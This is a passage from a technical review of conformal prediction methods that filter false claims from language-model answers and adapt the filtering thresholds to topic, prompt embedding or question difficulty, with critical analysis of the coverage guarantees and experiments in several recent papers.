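The guarantee holds on average over the whole mix of prompts. If the network predicts too large a gap for landmarks, their threshold is too low and false claims get through. Overcoverage on other topics can still keep the average at 80%. Rubashevskii and colleagues prove nothing about coverage within a topic. Cherian and colleagues' regression guarantees coverage for each topic that has its own term, but the operator has to choose the terms.

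### The older practice of rescaling scores

Statisticians have long rescaled scores in this way when predicting numbers. From 2008, Papadopoulos and others divided prediction errors by an estimate of their usual size, so that intervals widened for difficult inputs. *Rectifying Conformity Scores for Better Conditional Coverage* (Plassier, Fishkov and colleagues, 2025) replaced the usual size with the quantile on which coverage depends. The claim filter builds directly on this method, and Panov worked on both.

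Plassier and colleagues also work out what an inaccurate prediction costs. Let ε(x) be the coverage error at x if the operator used the prediction directly, without calibration. After calibration, coverage at x is

1 − α + ε(x), give or take L × (|average of ε| + 1/(n+1) + 1/(4√(n+2))),

where L measures how much more tightly the rescaled scores cluster at x than in the whole mix. With 960 calibration prompts, the last term is 0.8 percentage points before multiplication by L. So if the predictions are right on average but would give only 70% coverage on landmarks, calibration leaves landmarks near 70%. It removes the average error and very little else.

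This bound assumes independent draws and smoothly distributed scores, but all answers without false claims have the same V. More importantly, nobody knows ε(x). Plassier and colleagues prove that if a local estimate replaces the network, coverage at typical inputs approaches the target as the data grow. The local estimate uses nearby examples, and its neighbourhoods must shrink while still containing many examples. In 32 dimensions, halving a neighbourhood's width cuts the number of evenly spread examples inside it by a factor of about four billion.

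Plassier and colleagues found the same dependence on the fit in a simulation with one input variable. They set a 90% coverage target and mixed increasing amounts of noise into the true quantile. The 10th percentile of coverage across inputs was 90% with no noise, 84% with one-third noise, 75% with two-thirds noise and 59% when the estimate was pure noise. The average coverage guarantee held throughout.

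On 12 real regression datasets, rescaling with the learned quantiles improved coverage in the worst-covered slab of inputs, a region between two parallel boundaries that holds at least a fifth of the data. For one kind of prediction region, coverage in that slab rose from 73–84% to 83–91%. The method of Gibbs and colleagues did about as well on ten datasets but found no solution on the other two. It also took at least 200 times as long, because it solved a new optimisation problem for every test case. With rescaling, the median prediction region was usually smaller, but the average one was larger because the hardest inputs got very large regions.

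### Eight topics without topic labels

Rubashevskii and colleagues tested the filter on long answers about people, cities, films, inventions, books, artworks, landmarks and events. They generated 300 answers per topic with each of three models, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and had GPT-4o label the claims. An answer was acceptable only if the filter left no false claim in it. Of each model's 2,400 answers, they used 720 to train the network, 960 to set the common factor and 720 for testing. They calibrated the single comparison threshold on all 1,680 non-test answers.

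In the revised version, which averages over 100 random splits, a single threshold set for 80% coverage gave per-topic coverage between 73% and 86% for Mistral and between 65% and 88% for Gemma. Across the eight topics, coverage differed from the target by an average of 3.60 percentage points for Mistral and 6.45 for Gemma. The learned thresholds reduced these differences to 0.87 and 0.85. Thresholds set with the topic labels, as in Mondrian calibration, reduced them to 0.33 and 0.50.

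The first version used only ten splits, but its results show how the two models differed by topic:

| Topic | Mistral, single threshold | Mistral, learned | Gemma, single threshold | Gemma, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventions | 85% | 82% | 85% | 80% |
| People | 81% | 79% | 74% | 80% |
| Artworks | 77% | 79% | 68% | 77% |
| Books | 82% | 81% | 86% | 82% |
| Cities | 78% | 79% | 86% | 77% |
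| Films | 82% | 81% | 88% | 80% |
| Landmarks | 73% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Events | 77% | 81% | 73% | 83% |

Under a single threshold, landmarks were Mistral's worst topic, but Gemma's coverage on them was almost exactly on target. An operator who changes models therefore can't reuse the old topic adjustments. Difficulty doesn't explain which topics are undercovered. Rubashevskii and colleagues describe inventions as a more complex topic, yet it was overcovered for both models. The single threshold removed 88% of the claims about inventions, compared with 82% of Mistral's claims about landmarks. Confident mistakes cause undercoverage, so a topic on which the model is unsure can still be safe after filtering.

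These eight topics are a favourable test because their prompt embeddings form well-separated clusters when plotted, so the network could infer the topic labels almost directly. That is useful to an operator who has no labels, but it doesn't show that the network can distinguish a famous landmark from an obscure one. Nobody measured coverage by popularity within a topic, where two prompts may differ only in a name.

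The revised version also compares the method with Cherian and colleagues' boosted conditional method, which overcovered. Gibbs and colleagues prove a bound on how much excess coverage can come from conditional calibration without randomisation. With 210 calibration prompts per topic, the bound is 3.8 points for one term per topic (eight in total) and 19 points for 40 terms. Tied scores can increase the excess further. A fair comparison would use the randomised version, which has no excess on average, or at least match the number of terms to the size of the calibration set.

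### What averaging over splits hides

Rubashevskii and colleagues calculated the deviations of 0.87 and 0.85 by averaging each topic's coverage over the splits and then measuring how far that average was from 80%. A topic with 74% coverage in half the splits and 86% in the rest would therefore have a deviation of zero, even though an operator, who calibrates only once, would get either 74% or 86%.

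In a single split, a topic's measured coverage typically differed from its average by about six points. Some of that is noise from the test sample, which alone gives a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2/90), or 4.2 points, with about 90 test prompts per topic and true coverage of 80%. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) gives the distribution of measured coverage when both the calibration and test sets are finite. With a separate threshold computed from a topic's 210 calibration answers, that distribution has a standard deviation of 5.0 points. Most of the six-point spread would therefore appear even with perfect topic labels.

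The variation that remains after removing test noise affects users. A rough estimate of how much a topic's true coverage varies from one calibration to the next is √(6² − 4.2²), or about 4.3 points, compared with 2.7 points for a separate threshold calibrated on 210 answers. If the 4.3-point variation follows a bell curve centred on 80%, a topic has about a one-in-eight chance of true coverage below 75%. With eight topics, an operator should expect about one to fall below 75% after any given calibration.

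On this estimate, a learned threshold misses the target on a topic by an average of about 3.5 points, above or below. This is still clearly better than the single threshold's 6.45 for Gemma, but about the same as its 3.60 for Mistral, because the single threshold is based on 1,680 answers and varies very little between splits. The learned thresholds remove a persistent bias against particular topics, but for Mistral they replace it with a random error of about the same size.

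The number of splits also affects the reported deviations. With a spread of six points, an average over 100 splits has a standard error of 0.6 points, so even an unbiased method would show a deviation of about 0.5. The deviations of 0.33 and 0.50 for thresholds set with topic labels are therefore about what chance would produce. In the first version's tables, which use ten splits, the learned thresholds have average deviations of 1.1 points for Mistral and 1.5 for Gemma.

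Every split draws on the same 300 answers per topic, so adding more splits cannot remove the error that comes from this limited sample. If a single threshold covered 80% of every topic, samples of this size would still show an average deviation of about 1.7 points. Mistral's deviation of 3.60 points is about twice that, and Gemma's 6.45 is nearly four times. Setting thresholds separately by topic removes even the chance differences between topics, because the thresholds are fitted to the same pool of answers that supplies the test prompts. By the rank argument, their average coverage over all possible splits of a fixed pool must fall within 0.2 points of the target. Part of the improvement in the experiment would therefore not carry over to fresh prompts. Generating a new set of test answers on each topic would show how much.

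In a second experiment, on multiple-choice questions from 16 MMLU subjects, Rubashevskii and colleagues evaluated each split separately. They compared the two methods' absolute coverage errors for every combination of subject, split and target, using 20 splits and seven coverage targets from 20% to 50%. With both Mistral and Llama, the learned thresholds came closer to the target more often than the single threshold did. Because each split is evaluated separately, this is better evidence for an operator who calibrates once. However, the targets are well below the 80% used in the first experiment, and the comparison uses the ratio of the two methods' errors, so errors of two points and one point count the same as errors of 20 points and ten. The smallest subjects also have only about 32 test questions, which gives measured coverage a standard deviation of seven to nine points at these targets.

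### Most of the text still disappears

Every method in the eight-topic experiment removes about 80% to 90% of the claims. In the first version, the learned thresholds lowered the average share removed from 84% to 81% for Mistral and from 83% to 81% for Gemma. Some readers would find an answer useful with only a fifth of its claims left, but many answers could be empty even if the average is a fifth.

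Far fewer claims were false than were removed. Rubashevskii and colleagues measured how well six confidence scores pick out false claims, on a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores roughly the share of claims that are false. The random ranking scored 0.19 for Mistral and 0.14 for Gemma, so roughly 19% of Mistral's claims and 14% of Gemma's were false. This means at least three-quarters of the claims removed from Mistral's answers were true, as were more than four-fifths of those removed from Gemma's. The best confidence score, which tries to separate the model's uncertainty about a claim's content from uncertainty about its wording, scored only 0.36 for Mistral and 0.24 for Gemma.

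Prompt-level thresholds can recover a little of this lost text. For Mistral's answers about artworks, coverage rose from 77% to 79% while the share of claims removed fell from 90% to 82%. Coverage also rose for answers about landmarks, with slightly fewer claims removed. A single threshold for a whole topic can't raise coverage and keep more claims, since keeping more claims can only lower coverage. The network's thresholds must therefore reflect differences between prompts on the same topic, though the experiment doesn't identify them.

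Severe deletion is common when confidence scores are weak. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models*, found that an earlier filter for multi-step reasoning kept an average of 17% of the steps on one question-answering dataset and left many outputs empty. Mohri and Hashimoto could keep most of the claims, but their model, questions and targets were different, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the score. The more accurate scores in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* are more direct evidence that better scores preserve more text. A network that sets the threshold can't improve the scores, because it only sets the cutoff for each answer's list of claims.

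## Thresholds that follow question difficulty (2026)

A threshold learned from a prompt's embedding depends only on the wording of the question. Sampling several answers gives more evidence of difficulty, because a model's answers tend to look worse when the question is hard. In March 2026, Ye and colleagues used this evidence in Conditional Factuality Control, a method that returns a set of sampled answers and adjusts the threshold to the question's apparent difficulty. They wanted the set to contain a correct answer equally often on easy and hard questions.

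### Reading difficulty from the samples

A separate model, the verifier, gives each sampled answer a confidence score between 0 and 1. (The paper works with a verifier loss, which is 1 minus this score.) The method needs two numbers for each calibration question:

- The success score is the highest confidence among the correct samples. A set contains a correct answer exactly when its threshold is no higher than this score.
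- The difficulty is the mean verifier loss over all the samples, right or wrong. It needs no labels, so the system can also compute it for a new question.

Suppose five answers to an easy question, with difficulty 0.10, score 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.88 and 0.85, and the first is correct. Five answers to a hard question, with difficulty 0.60, score 0.55, 0.48, 0.40, 0.32 and 0.25, and only the second is correct. A single threshold of 0.60 keeps all five answers to the easy question and none to the hard one. If the threshold is instead 0.93 for the easy question and 0.45 for the hard one, the easy question keeps one answer and the hard one keeps two, and both sets contain a correct answer.

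In most of the experiments, Ye and colleagues make the threshold a quadratic function of difficulty and fit it to the success scores with the augmented quantile regression of Gibbs and colleagues. By the theorem, coverage is at least 1−α when the questions are weighted by any non-negative quadratic function of difficulty. As with the cubic functions of page views, this guarantee doesn't extend to a single band of difficulty, such as the hardest fifth.

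Repeated attempts at a problem reveal a lot about its difficulty. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) examines 192,315 answers by the model DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 problems, and predicts whether each answer is right from the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem. Given one right and one wrong answer, this predictor ranks the right one higher about 87% of the time, even though 92% of the problems had only one other attempt. On 64 difficult science questions with 256 attempts each, it did so about 92% of the time.

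That predictor uses information about which of the other attempts were right, which a deployed system doesn't have, so the deployed system has to rely on the verifier. If the model makes the same plausible mistake five times and the verifier scores it highly, the question counts as easy and gets a strict threshold. Ye and colleagues also sort their real test questions by measures taken from the samples, so their results show only how even coverage is across apparent difficulty.

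An independent measure of difficulty would make a stronger test. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) defines difficulty as the share of a chosen group of models that answer a problem wrongly. This measure depends on the models chosen and requires a known correct answer, so it could sort a labelled test set by difficulty but could not rate a user's new question. Salem and colleagues ran a similar check on multiple-choice questions, using a different model to estimate difficulty.

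A model's confidence also depends on its instructions. When Salem and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to reason step by step but kept the old threshold, the error rate among answered questions was 20%, twice the limit. Recalibrating the threshold lowered the error rate to 7% but also reduced the share of questions answered from 67% to 36%. A difficulty scale built on confidence scores would probably also need refitting when the instructions change.

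### Questions with no correct sample

The matchability ceiling applies here too, since no threshold can put a correct answer in the set when every sample is wrong. In their synthetic experiments, Ye and colleagues give such a question the worst possible success score, which is 0 on the confidence scale. A threshold of 0 then passes the formal test, even though the set contains no correct answer.

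This leaves a gap in the coverage theorem. Its proof treats passing the threshold as equivalent to having a correct answer in the set, which is true only if at least one sample is correct. The theorem therefore needs the assumption that sampling always produces a correct answer. The coverage figures reported for the synthetic data don't have this problem, because they are based on actual correct answers.

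The paper's test on Flickr8k, a collection of photographs, shows the ceiling. A model wrote up to two captions for each photograph, and returning every caption covered 97.8% of all images but only 95.6% of those in the worst-covered difficulty group. Meeting a 99% target overall or a 97% target for that group was therefore impossible.

Meeting a coverage target in every difficulty group requires better sampling than meeting the same target on average. If 10% of questions have no correct sample and all of them are in the hardest fifth, a system can still reach 90% coverage overall. But no threshold can raise coverage in the hardest fifth above 50%, because half of its questions have no correct sample.

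An operator can estimate the floor on the error level before choosing a target. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* uses

minimum error level = (number of calibration questions with no correct sample) / (n+1).

With 1,000 calibration questions, of which 120 have no correct sample, the floor on the error level is 120/1,001, or 12.0%. The paper's calibration rule requires 121/1,001, because it allows for the new question failing as well. In tests with six datasets and five models, coverage typically missed the target when the chosen error level was below the floor and met it otherwise. Drawing more samples lowered the floor, but each additional sample helped less. Counting the questions with no correct sample in each difficulty group would show which group makes a target infeasible.

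For factual questions, the floor can be very high. Azizi sampled 50 answers to each test question in SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions, from each of three small models. Depending on the model, only 21% to 37% of questions had a correct answer among the samples. Model size helped only a little, with the share of questions with a correct sample across six datasets rising from 61% for Qwen3-8B to 66% for Qwen3-32B.

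### What the experiments found

Ye and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and TriviaQA. For the synthetic test, they used 10,000 calibration questions and 10,000 test questions, with 50 samples per question, and measured coverage in ten equal groups by difficulty. Llama 3 8B answered the GSM8K and TriviaQA questions. On GSM8K, they used five samples per problem and five difficulty groups. On TriviaQA, they used up to 20 samples per question but only two groups. The hard group held roughly the 7.5% of questions with the most varied answers or the worst verifier loss, so calibration on TriviaQA amounts to little more than setting a separate threshold for each group.

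Each cell gives average coverage, coverage in the worst group, and the average number of answers per set:

| Method | Synthetic, 90% target | GSM8K, 95% target | TriviaQA, 70% target | TriviaQA, 80% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of top-ranked answers | 90.6% / 58.2% / 16.0 | 96.4% / 86.5% / 1.00 | 73.4% / 55.9% / 1.00 | 81.6% / 69.7% / 1.75 |
| Single threshold | 90.2% / 57.4% / 16.7 | 95.1% / 79.9% / 4.73 | 69.5% / 49.3% / 0.90 | 80.0% / 65.1% / 1.43 |
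| Learned threshold, no conformal correction | 90.2% / 84.3% / 15.7 | 94.9% / 88.5% / 4.01 | 69.5% / 68.7% / 0.97 | 79.6% / 76.3% / 1.69 |
| Corrected threshold | 90.3% / 88.7% / 15.5 | 95.0% / 88.9% / 4.08 | 69.6% / 68.9% / 0.97 | 79.6% / 76.3% / 1.69 |
| Corrected threshold, truncated set | – | 94.8% / 88.5% / 2.35 | 68.4% / 62.8% / 0.88 | 76.2% / 65.4% / 1.21 |

The synthetic result is about as good as it could be. With 1,000 test questions per group, measured coverage has a standard error of nearly one percentage point, so even if true coverage were exactly 90% in all ten groups, the lowest of the ten measurements would average about 88.5%.

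TriviaQA provides the best evidence on real questions. At the 70% target, the corrected threshold raised coverage in the hard group from 49% to 69%. Because that group is small, coverage of the remaining questions had to fall by only about 1.5 points to keep the average the same. The sets average fewer than one answer because some are empty. An empty set counts as a failure here, unlike in a claim filter.

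On GSM8K the improvement over a single threshold is also large, but the single threshold is a weak comparison. Returning only the verifier's top-ranked answer covered 96.4% of problems and 86.5% of the worst group. The larger sets gained only about two points over this in the worst group, where results varied by a similar amount between random splits. At a 90% target, the top-ranked answer had higher average coverage than the truncated sets (96.4% against 90.2%) and worst-group coverage within 0.2 points of theirs, with fewer answers. Ranking compares answers to the same problem, so it doesn't matter if every answer to a hard problem has a low score.

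At that target, drawing 20 samples per problem instead of five raised worst-group coverage with the full corrected sets only from 86.4% to 87.7%, while the average set grew from 2.2 answers to 7.5.

### What truncation removes

The version that Ye and colleagues present as their main method on real data truncates each set. It goes through the kept answers in the order the model produced them and stops at the one with the highest confidence. On GSM8K, adjusting the threshold to difficulty lowered the average set size from 4.73 answers to 4.08, and truncation lowered it further to 2.35.

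Truncation can also delete the only correct answer. In the hard question above, the threshold of 0.45 keeps a wrong answer scored at 0.55 and the correct one at 0.48. If the model produced the wrong answer first, the truncated set stops there and leaves out the correct one. The coverage theorem applies to the full set, so it does not guarantee that the truncated set will contain a correct answer at the same rate.

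The damage is clearest on TriviaQA with an 80% target, where truncation cut average coverage from 79.6% to 76.2% and worst-group coverage from 76.3% to 65.4%. The single threshold had given almost the same worst-group coverage, so users with hard questions lost nearly all the benefit of the adjusted threshold.

Another variant keeps the full set and aims for slightly more than the stated target. With a stated target of 70% on TriviaQA, it reached 69.2% in the worst group, compared with 62.8% for the truncated version. Nearly all of that difference comes from keeping the full set, which reached 68.9% even without the stricter target.

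### Does the conformal correction matter?

On real data, the learned threshold did almost as well without the conformal correction as with it. The two versions were within half a point of each other in the worst group on GSM8K and within 0.2 points on TriviaQA, with nearly identical set sizes. This is expected when the threshold function has only two or three coefficients and calibration data is plentiful. The correction still provides the formal guarantee, and it would matter more with many features or few labels.

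The 4.4-point gap on synthetic data is harder to explain. Ye and colleagues attribute it to the correction, which adds the new question to the fit. But each difficulty group has about 1,000 calibration questions, so one more would change the balance of successes and failures in a group by only about 0.1 percentage points. The two methods probably also differ in how they fit the threshold function. Running the same regression on the same features, with and without the new question, would isolate the effect of the correction.

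### A guarantee for the calibration set in use

The coverage theorem holds on average over possible calibration sets. The stricter variant is meant to guarantee coverage for the particular set the operator has drawn. It replaces the error level α with α − ε, where ε shrinks as √(log(1/δ)/N) for N calibration questions, and adds a penalty that discourages large coefficients. The stated guarantee is coverage of at least 1−α, with probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the calibration set.

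Ye and colleagues call this conditional coverage, but the probability is conditional on the calibration data, not on difficulty. It is averaged over all questions, with no minimum coverage for hard ones. The proof applies the earlier theorem only with every question weighted equally.

Another weak step in the proof is that it starts from the theorem for regression without a penalty, although Gibbs and colleagues showed that a penalty opens a gap in coverage. Weakening the penalty narrows that gap, but in the proof it also makes the thresholds less stable and so requires a larger ε. The proof also assumes that success scores are smoothly distributed, which is false when every question without a correct sample has the same score.

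The synthetic experiments used δ = 0.90. The guarantee holds with probability at least 1−δ, so its confidence level was only 10%. By the paper's formula, 95% confidence would require an ε about 5.3 times as large, and therefore larger sets.

### When adapting the threshold makes sets smaller

Ye and colleagues also prove that thresholds adapted to difficulty can produce smaller sets on average than a single threshold with the same overall coverage. Let C_t(u) be the share of samples that a threshold must keep in order to cover a fraction u of the questions at difficulty t. The main assumptions are:

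1. Success scores have a continuous distribution at every difficulty, which rules out questions with no correct sample.
2. Harder questions tend to have lower success scores.
3. At any given difficulty, each additional point of coverage costs at least as many extra answers as the one before.
4. An additional point of coverage never costs more on a hard question than on an easy one.

Under these assumptions, lowering coverage on the easy questions, which a single threshold overcovers, removes at least as many answers as raising coverage on the hard questions adds. The ideal thresholds, which give every difficulty the same coverage, therefore keep no more answers on average than a single threshold does. The same holds for the fitted thresholds in the limit if they approach the ideal ones at every question as the calibration set grows.

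The fourth assumption is doubtful, because correct answers to hard questions are often rare and poorly ranked. Together, the assumptions also come close to requiring that equal coverage take the same number of samples on easy and hard questions. Unless many verifier scores are exactly 0 or 1, every curve C_t runs from no samples at zero coverage to all samples at full coverage. If the curve for hard questions never rises faster than the one for easy questions, and both have the same start and end, they must be the same curve.

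When that isn't true, adapting the threshold can enlarge the sets. Suppose easy and hard questions are equally common. If raising coverage on hard questions from 80% to 90% adds six answers per question, and lowering it on easy ones from 100% to 90% removes two, the average set grows by two answers.

This happened in most of the paper's synthetic tests:

| Target coverage | Average set, single threshold | Average set, adapted threshold | Worst group, single threshold | Worst group, adapted threshold |
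|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 16.7 | 15.5 | 57% | 89% |
| 85% | 12.1 | 12.4 | 47% | 83% |
| 80% | 9.3 | 10.4 | 38% | 77% |
| 70% | 6.0 | 7.5 | 27% | 67% |
| 60% | 4.1 | 5.6 | 19% | 56% |

The adapted sets were smaller only at the 90% target and larger at all seven lower targets in the full results. Many operators would accept one or two extra answers per set to raise the worst group's coverage from 27% to 67%, but they should plan for the larger sets.

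### Predicting which questions need more samples

Other methods adjust the number of samples, either instead of the threshold or along with it. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression* (2025) sets how many samples to draw for each prompt before the model answers it. If that number exceeds the sampling budget, the system abstains on that prompt. The method therefore treats difficulty as the number of attempts a question requires, and it can decline the hardest questions while still answering the rest.

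*SAFER* (2025) calibrates one sampling budget for all questions. For a given budget, it computes an upper confidence limit on the share of questions for which none of the sampled answers would be acceptable, and it chooses a budget that keeps this limit below the permitted error level. If even the largest budget fails this test, the system makes no predictions at that error level. This prevents an operator from promising an average error rate that the system cannot meet, but using the same budget for every question does not guarantee that rate for the hardest ones.

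*MiRD* (2026) separates failing to sample a correct answer from failing to select one. To calibrate the selection step, it scores the reference answer directly, so it can keep calibration questions for which the model never produced a correct answer. Dropping those questions would make the calibration set easier than the questions users ask. The method assumes that questions with a successful sample are exchangeable with the whole calibration set. Questions with a successful sample are probably easier on average, which would tend to make the threshold more cautious than necessary.

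*Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) instead computes a confidence score from the model's internal representations and uses it in the standard procedure, with one threshold for all questions. A better score can reduce selection failures but not sampling failures.

Azizi tested a threshold that loosens as a model's answers to a question disagree more. The model rewrites each question in several ways and answers each version several times. Giving disagreement among answers to the same version its own weight made almost no difference, with sets averaging about 2.21 groups of equivalent answers either way. In a wider test, changing the weights altered the set size for only 3.6% of questions on average. In most cases, coverage had already reached the maximum that sampling allowed.

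Azizi also trained a classifier to predict, from the question alone, whether the samples would include a correct answer. The system then calibrates only on questions that the classifier accepts. If a share ρ of the accepted questions have no correct sample, coverage among them lies between

1 − α − ρ and 1 − ρ.

With a 90% target and ρ = 20%, that is between 70% and 80%. Across 78 evaluations, coverage averaged 74% on accepted questions and 65% on all questions. These averages are over different sets of questions, so the method did not raise coverage on the hard ones. On PopQA, which asks about entities of varying popularity, coverage fell short of the target in 19 of 20 evaluations, even after allowing some tolerance.

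A system can also warn that all of its answers may be wrong. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) estimates the probability of answers the model has not yet produced. In Azizi's tests with 50 answers per question, its calibration step added a warning to 85% of questions, and 38% of those warnings were right. A detector trained on the sampled answers warned on 46% of questions and was right 57% of the time. If a right warning counts as a success, the calibration step reached 99% and the detector 92%, both above the 90% target.

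## Choosing the variables to condition on (2024–2026)

Methods that adapt the threshold hold coverage steady only across the variables someone has chosen. Suppose medical questions have their own threshold and exactly 90% coverage. Half of them concern common drugs, with coverage of 99%, and half concern rarely prescribed ones, with coverage of 81%:

0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 81% = 90%.

Of 1,000 such questions, 100 get an answer with a false claim, and 95 of those are about rare drugs. An audit by topic would find nothing wrong. Adding the drug's rarity as a variable would expose the gap, but there could be another gap among the questions about rare drugs, for instance between adult and child doses.

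Conditioning on one variable can widen a coverage gap within a group. Zhang and Candès (2024), in *Posterior Conformal Prediction*, predicted how much Americans use medical services and gave women and men separate thresholds. Coverage for women whose other characteristics were more typical of men was lower than under a single threshold. These women are a small minority of women, so their scores have little effect on the women's threshold, whereas a single threshold also uses the scores of men who resemble them. Separate thresholds for each topic could similarly lower coverage for a question about a sports injury that is filed under medicine.

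### From page views to embeddings

In 2024 researchers picked the variables by hand. Cherian and colleagues used page views for biographies, and they considered the medical area and the source of the question for medical questions. Their method accepts any feature of the prompt or the model's answer, such as the length of either. Liu and Wu chose demographic attributes, partly because bias in biographies had long been studied.

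Hand-picked variables make the guarantee easy to state, but someone has to guess in advance where the model fails. Many also apply to only one kind of prompt; nationality, for example, doesn't apply to a recipe. The methods of 2026 use variables that a system can compute for almost any prompt, such as an embedding or the apparent difficulty of a question. These need less guesswork, but an embedding's dimensions are hard to interpret, and the accuracy of a difficulty estimate depends on the model that scores the answers.

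### What a good variable needs

The system must compute the variable before it releases the answer, and in the same way for calibration prompts and new ones. The variable can depend on the draft answer, because filtering happens after the model has written the draft, so answer length and disagreement between samples both qualify. The number of claims that survive the filter can't be used, because it depends on the threshold, which the system sets using the variable.

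A useful variable also predicts where errors survive the filter. In the biography data, page views predicted this, but warning signs in the text did not. A rough proxy shows only part of a gap in coverage. If a measure of rarity puts a fifth of each half of the drug questions in the wrong half, the two halves appear to have 95.4% and 84.6% coverage instead of 99% and 81%.

Each new variable also has to leave enough calibration data in every group. Ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 combinations, and each would need at least nine calibration examples to have its own threshold at a 90% coverage target.

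The last requirement is that the variable should match a difference users care about, which statistics can't determine. Patients may reasonably object if answers about women's health are less reliable than answers about men's, even if sex is a weak predictor of errors overall. Few would ask for equal coverage across the values of an embedding component. An operator can include both kinds of variable, stating the guarantee for the named groups and using embedding components to reduce variation within those groups.

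### How much the choice changes the result

Ye and colleagues compared three ways of describing difficulty on TriviaQA, with a target of 70%. The first made the threshold a linear function of entropy, which measures how much the sampled answers vary. The second used the worst verifier loss among the samples. The third, which they adopted, puts a question in the hard group if it ranks high on either measure. The table gives coverage in the worst group, with the average number of answers per set in brackets:

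| Difficulty measure | Truncated set | Full set, slightly stricter target |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 45.1% (1.02) | 53.2% (1.32) |
| Worst verifier loss | 56.5% (0.99) | 57.4% (1.26) |
| Two groups, from both measures | 62.8% (0.88) | 69.2% (0.99) |

A single threshold gave 49.3%, and always returning the top-ranked answer gave 55.9%. The entropy threshold did worse than always returning the top-ranked answer, even with full sets, which were about a third larger.

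The comparison is partly circular. The two baselines have the same worst-group figures whichever measure sets the threshold, so all three measures must have been scored on the same groups, which are the two defined by the adopted measure. A regression balances coverage across the groups it fits, so this scoring favored the adopted measure. The comparison also changes the shape of the threshold function along with the variable, because the alternatives had to approximate a sharp division with a straight line. Scoring all three measures on groups that none of them used, such as subject or a different model's error rate, would be fairer.

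The same caution applies, less strongly, to the two biography studies, which measured coverage on groups defined by the same variables they had fitted. Checking the groups an operator has promised to protect is still reasonable, but good coverage on those groups is little evidence that the method handles variables left out of the fit.

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* avoids this problem by scoring coverage on eight topic labels that its network never sees. With Mistral 7B and an 80% target, Rubashevskii and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time and averaged over 50 random splits. A single threshold missed the target by an average of 3.63 points per topic, and thresholds set with the topic labels missed by 0.36. The learned thresholds gave these ranges:

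| Part of the method varied | Settings tried | Average deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding model | 4 | 0.52–0.84 |
| Number of components kept, from 4 to 32 | 4 | 0.52–1.49 |
| Division between training and calibration | 5 | 0.52–0.74 |
| Network design and training | 5 | 0.42–1.90 |

Every setting beat the single threshold. The worst result, 1.90, came from stopping the network's training too early. Deeper networks and more components made the predictions less stable. Most of the smaller differences are probably noise, since even an unbiased method would show an average deviation of about 0.7 after 50 splits. The four embedding models are therefore practically indistinguishable on this test.

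### Groups learned from the calibration scores

Instead of choosing a variable, an operator can let an algorithm look for groups of inputs that need similar thresholds. *Conformal Prediction with Learned Features* (Kiyani, Pappas and Hassani, 2024) illustrates this with a single input between −1 and 1. The outcome is noisier when the input is positive. The sign of the input does not improve the best prediction of the outcome, but it determines the right threshold.

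Their method fixes the number of groups, m, and alternates between two steps:

1. Given the groups, set each group's threshold at the level that covers 1−α of its calibration scores.
2. Given the thresholds, assign each input to the group whose threshold has the lowest expected pinball loss there.

Nobody can observe the expected loss at a single input, so a classifier learns from all the calibration data how to assign inputs to groups. It gives each input a probability of belonging to each group, and the system samples a group from those probabilities. Using more groups can match the ideal threshold more closely, but leaves fewer examples in each group.

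Kiyani and colleagues tested the method on the simulation that Jung and colleagues had used, with 20 overlapping groups defined by ten yes-or-no features. They gave BatchGCP the definitions of 18 groups but gave their own method no group definitions. With 50,000 calibration examples and 25 learned groups, their method matched BatchGCP on those 18 groups and had better coverage on the other two, because it had learned the tenth feature from the data.

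Zhang and Candès also learn from the scores, but they don't force each input into one group. They treat the distribution of scores at an input x as a mixture of a few shared patterns, with proportions π₁(x), π₂(x) and so on. Two inputs count as similar if they have similar proportions, however different they look. To set a threshold, the method draws a number of pattern labels at random from the new input's proportions. If pattern k comes up L_k times, calibration input i gets a weight proportional to

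π₁(X_i)^L₁ × π₂(X_i)^L₂ × …

Suppose there are two patterns, "reliable" and "error-prone", and five draws give four of the first and one of the second. A calibration prompt with proportions of 0.8 and 0.2 then gets 64 times the weight of one with 0.2 and 0.8. The random draws are necessary because the exact proportions could identify the new input uniquely, and conditioning on them would then require pointwise coverage, which is impossible. More draws describe the input more precisely but leave fewer calibration examples with substantial weight.

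On the crime data that Gibbs and colleagues had used, this method brought coverage in the worst region close to the 90% target. A single threshold gave about 80% coverage there, with intervals of about the same length. The method works best when a few patterns describe the model's errors. If the errors vary in many unrelated ways, it needs more patterns, and the intervals widen. Neither paper includes tests on generated text.

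### Why the choice needs separate data

Learning groups from the calibration scores and then calibrating on the same scores can destroy even the average guarantee. In an extreme case, a flexible classifier memorises the calibration set. It puts the prompts with the higher half of the scores in group A and the rest in group B, using details of their wording that have nothing to do with reliability. At a 90% target, group B's threshold is the 45th percentile of all scores and group A's is the 95th. Each group appears to have 90% coverage. New prompts, however, fall into the two groups at random, so their true coverage is

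0.5 × 45% + 0.5 × 95% = 70%.

The accident does no harm when the calibration data are separate. Grouping by wording still splits the prompts at random, so both groups get roughly the pooled threshold and at least 90% coverage. But using half of 1,000 labelled prompts to learn the groups leaves only 500 for calibration, which raises the standard deviation of overall coverage from 0.9 to 1.3 percentage points.

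*Cluster Frequency Conformal Prediction for Local Coverage* (2026) proves the average guarantee for learned clusters. It fits the cluster centres and all the cluster statistics on separate data before calibration, so the scoring rule is fixed and the rank argument applies. Its stronger claim about coverage at each input requires the method to have recovered the true label distribution at that input. The embedding method of Rubashevskii and colleagues also relies on separating the fitting data from the calibration data.

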